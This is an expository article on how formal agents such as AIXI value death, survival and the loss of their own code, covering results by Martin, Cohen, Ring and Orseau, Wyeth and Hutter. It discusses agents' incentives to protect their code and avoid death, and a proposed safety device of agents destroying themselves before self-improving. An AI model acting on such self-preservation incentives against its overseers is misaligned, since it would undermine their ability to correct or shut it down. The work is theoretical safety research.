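Martin and colleagues prove how an agent that knows its environment behaves in two extreme cases. Certain death has a value of 0 in both. If rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, the agent avoids every action that is sure to kill it immediately. If all rewards are negative, every action it might survive has a negative value, so the agent takes an action that is sure to kill it whenever one is available. The self-preservation theorem covers only certain, immediate death, so an agent with positive rewards may still accept a considerable risk of dying for a large enough reward.

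A designer who wants the usual invariance to reward shifts can put an explicit death state in the model and shift its reward along with the others. Martin and colleagues instead consider using the effect as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, before it could improve itself to a superhuman level. They concede that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous and that giving it a relatively safe way to end itself would be difficult. Because each step of life would bring more negative reward, the agent would prefer a quick method that damaged its surroundings to a slow one that did not.

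### How survival changes a learning agent's beliefs

AIXI has to estimate its chance of dying. The estimate correctly tends to 0 in an environment that never ends, but Martin and colleagues show that it also tends to 0 in a dangerous environment.

The proof compares the true environment $\mu$ with a safe version, $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, which rescales the probabilities of the next observation so that they add up to 1. The observations have the same relative probabilities in both environments, but one always arrives in $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ and may not in $\mu$. Each time the agent survives a step, the ratio of its belief in $\mu$ to its belief in $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ is multiplied by the probability of survival under $\mu$. This ratio therefore never rises, and it falls whenever the agent survives a real risk of death.

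Suppose the true risk is 1% per step and the agent initially considers the two environments equally likely.

| Steps survived | Belief in the risky environment | Estimated risk at the next step | True chance of living this long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5% | 100% |
| 100 | 27% | 0.27% | 37% |
| 500 | 0.65% | 0.0065% | 0.66% |

For AIXI's full range of environments, let $\xi$ be the mixture of all of them. Its predictions converge to those of $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, because the total expected squared error has a finite limit:

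$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\big[(\mu_{\text{norm}}(o_t \mid h a_t) - \xi(o_t \mid h a_t))^2\big] \le \ln 2 \cdot K(\mu_{\text{norm}})$$

The proof's bound also holds on average over histories drawn from $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, in which the agent survives every step. This matters because no agent lives forever under a constant 1% risk of death, so a limit that holds only "with probability 1" in $\mu$ might seem vacuous.

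The agent becomes sure only that it will survive the actions it takes. Martin and colleagues imagine an agent that can either stay safely where it is or jump off a cliff and die. It never jumps, and as long as it stays put, $\mu$ and $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ predict the same observations, so its belief that jumping is fatal need not weaken, however long it lives.

False beliefs can last for the same reason. Badly chosen priors can make AIXI follow an arbitrary policy in this way. In *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, the agent keeps repeating one sentence because it believes it would never receive another reward if it stopped.

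### Whether survival justifies confidence

Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect, because the agent only ever experiences histories in which it is still alive. The agent's calculation is still correct if its prior matches the real mix of safe and risky worlds. If 1,000 agents start in safe worlds and 1,000 in worlds with a 1% risk of death per step, about 1,366 are alive after 100 steps, and 1,000 of them, or 73%, are in safe worlds. A survivor is therefore right to be 73% confident that its world is safe.

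However, the 366 survivors in dangerous worlds still face a risk of 1%, and their estimates get worse the longer they live. They cannot correct this error by observation, as they could a wrong belief about a coin, because the only event that could favour $\mu$ over $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ is the agent's own death. Watching other robots break down does not help to distinguish the two environments, because they break down just as often in $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, where only the agent always escapes.

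The prior limits how often this misleads an agent. If $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ took 20 more bits to describe than $\mu$, the agent would initially favour the dangerous world by a million to one. It would have to survive about 1,380 steps, each with a 1% risk of death, before it considered the two equally likely, and only about one agent in a million would live that long. So an agent with such a prior will usually die in a dangerous world before it becomes overconfident.

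Survival also provides little evidence about some kinds of danger. A world that is harmless for 999 steps and fatal at step 1,000 predicts the first 999 steps as well as a safe world does, so surviving them gives an agent no reason to favour the safe world.

The effect on caution can be large even when the belief is reasonable. Suppose the agent that began with equal beliefs is offered one chance to give up 0.2 units of reward to remove the risk of dying in the next step, and the rest of its life is worth 50 units. If the offer comes at the beginning, the agent estimates the risk at 0.5%, which makes protection worth 0.25, so it accepts. If the offer comes after 41 unprotected steps, its estimate has fallen to just under 0.4%, which makes protection worth just under 0.2, so it refuses. At the true risk of 1%, protection would have been worth 0.5.

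The untested belief about the cliff, by contrast, keeps AIXI alive. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers agents that explore enough for their value to approach the best still attainable in every computable environment. It proves that such an agent will, with probability 1, either destroy itself or reach a point after which it has no recognisable opportunity to do so. The proof assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly perfect reward forever. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, so if an opportunity with even a 1% chance of destruction keeps recurring, the agent will eventually be destroyed. AIXI escapes this result because it stops exploring, but as a result it never corrects some false beliefs.

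Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and rarely defers to it. But Mentee is only as safe as its mentor, because the mentor has to know which dangers to avoid.

### Dying and losing the original code

Ring and Orseau treated an agent's death as the loss of its code. This loss does not end the agent's interaction with its environment. A simpleton keeps acting and may even earn a high reward.

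| What happens | Do observations continue? | Is the original code intact? | Later reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment stops responding | no | no code is running | counts as 0 |
| The agent accepts a genuine Simpleton Gambit | yes | no | high |
| The environment installs a simpleton that earns nothing | yes | no | 0 |
| The owners install a better program | yes | no | possibly higher than before |

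The survival agent, whose utility depends only on its original code, would avoid all four. Only the first counts as death for the reward-maximiser of 2016. The two notions of death give the same value when a ruined agent earns 0 reward forever, because a simpleton with no reward is in the death state used in the equivalence proof.

Even then, death and becoming a simpleton differ if the designer shifts the rewards. Suppose an intact agent earns 0.5 per step and a simpleton earns 0. Subtracting 1 from both gives −0.5 and −1, so the agent still has a reason to protect its code. The shift makes death attractive only if death stops the rewards, whereas a simpleton keeps receiving them.

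The 2016 model can represent an agent's death as missing probability, but it cannot represent a change to the agent's code. In their 2025 paper on embeddedness failures, Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, where nothing in the game can overwrite how the player chooses.

### Missing probability as ignorance

A semimeasure always corresponds to an ordinary probability distribution over histories, some of which are finite, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes semimeasures this way. Researchers disagree about what a finite history represents. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter argue that when a program stops producing output, it is just as natural to say that it has stopped making predictions. The missing probability would then represent ignorance about what comes next.

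They know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death, and Wyeth repeats in *AIXI with general utility functions* that the death interpretation is not sufficiently justified. Nothing in the prior connects a program that stops producing output with the destruction of the agent's hardware. AIXI might expect to receive blank images forever after someone smashes its camera, and that prediction involves no missing probability. A program may also stop producing output after a history in which nothing dangerous happened.

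On this view, a semimeasure $\nu$ stands for a whole set of probability distributions, its core. Each of them distributes the missing probability in some way among the possible continuations of the history at which it went missing. Wyeth and Hutter value a policy by its expected utility under the worst of these distributions:

$$\min_{p\, \in\, \text{core}(\nu^\pi)} \mathbb{E}_p[u]$$

where $\nu^\pi$ is the semimeasure over histories that results when policy $\pi$ acts in $\nu$. The formula is a case of the Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities do not add up. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation pays 0 forever, which is exactly what death pays in the standard model. The two interpretations then recommend the same actions.

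They differ when the lowest reward is not 0. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 pays 1 and action 2 pays 2, but action 2 also has a 50% chance of ending the history before it pays. Step $t$ has a weight of $2^{-t}$. If missing probability means death, always taking action 2 is worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \times 2^{-t} \times 2 = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

If the missing probability means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 per step, which adds another 2/3. Some theorists would instead rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, which removes the danger.

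| Treatment of missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 | action 1 |
| Ignorance, with the worst continuation | 1 | 4/3 | action 2 |
| Rescaling | 1 | 2 | action 2 |

Rescaling turns $\mu$ into $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, so an agent starts with the confidence that AIXI acquires by surviving. If the designer subtracts 1 from both rewards, the lowest reward becomes 0, and under both of the first two treatments action 1 is worth 0 and action 2 is worth 1/3. The shift changes which action is better under the death interpretation, but not under the ignorance interpretation.

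This holds in general for the worst-case valuation. Every distribution in the core assigns probability only to infinite histories, so a constant added to every reward changes the value of every policy by the same amount. Take the agent that earns 0.5 for each of 100 steps, and suppose its rewards can range from 0 to 1:

| Rewards | Living | Ending, read as death | Ending, read as ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
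| Original | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| After subtracting 1 | −50 | 0 | −100 |

The agent that sought death after the shift now avoids the end of its history, because it values that end the same as 100 steps of the lowest possible reward. It can never strictly prefer an ending to every possible continuation. A designer may want such a preference, for example in a probe that should burn up after sending its data. The death interpretation allows this preference, because a designer can assign any utility to a finished history.

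Wyeth and Hutter's valuation has the advantage that a computer can approximate it from below for a wide class of utility functions, which is not generally possible under the death interpretation if rewards can be negative. But they acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and suggest that a better-founded way of rescaling might exist. Their earlier result on joint AIXI, which learns every deterministic environment once its probabilities are rescaled, also suggests that missing probability can be a defect in the predictions.

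The proposed safety device depends on the choice of interpretation, because negative rewards would lead an agent to destroy itself only if it expected destruction to end its history and valued that ending at 0. An agent that assumed the worst about missing probability would have no such incentive, nor would one that expected a broken sensor to keep giving it negative rewards.
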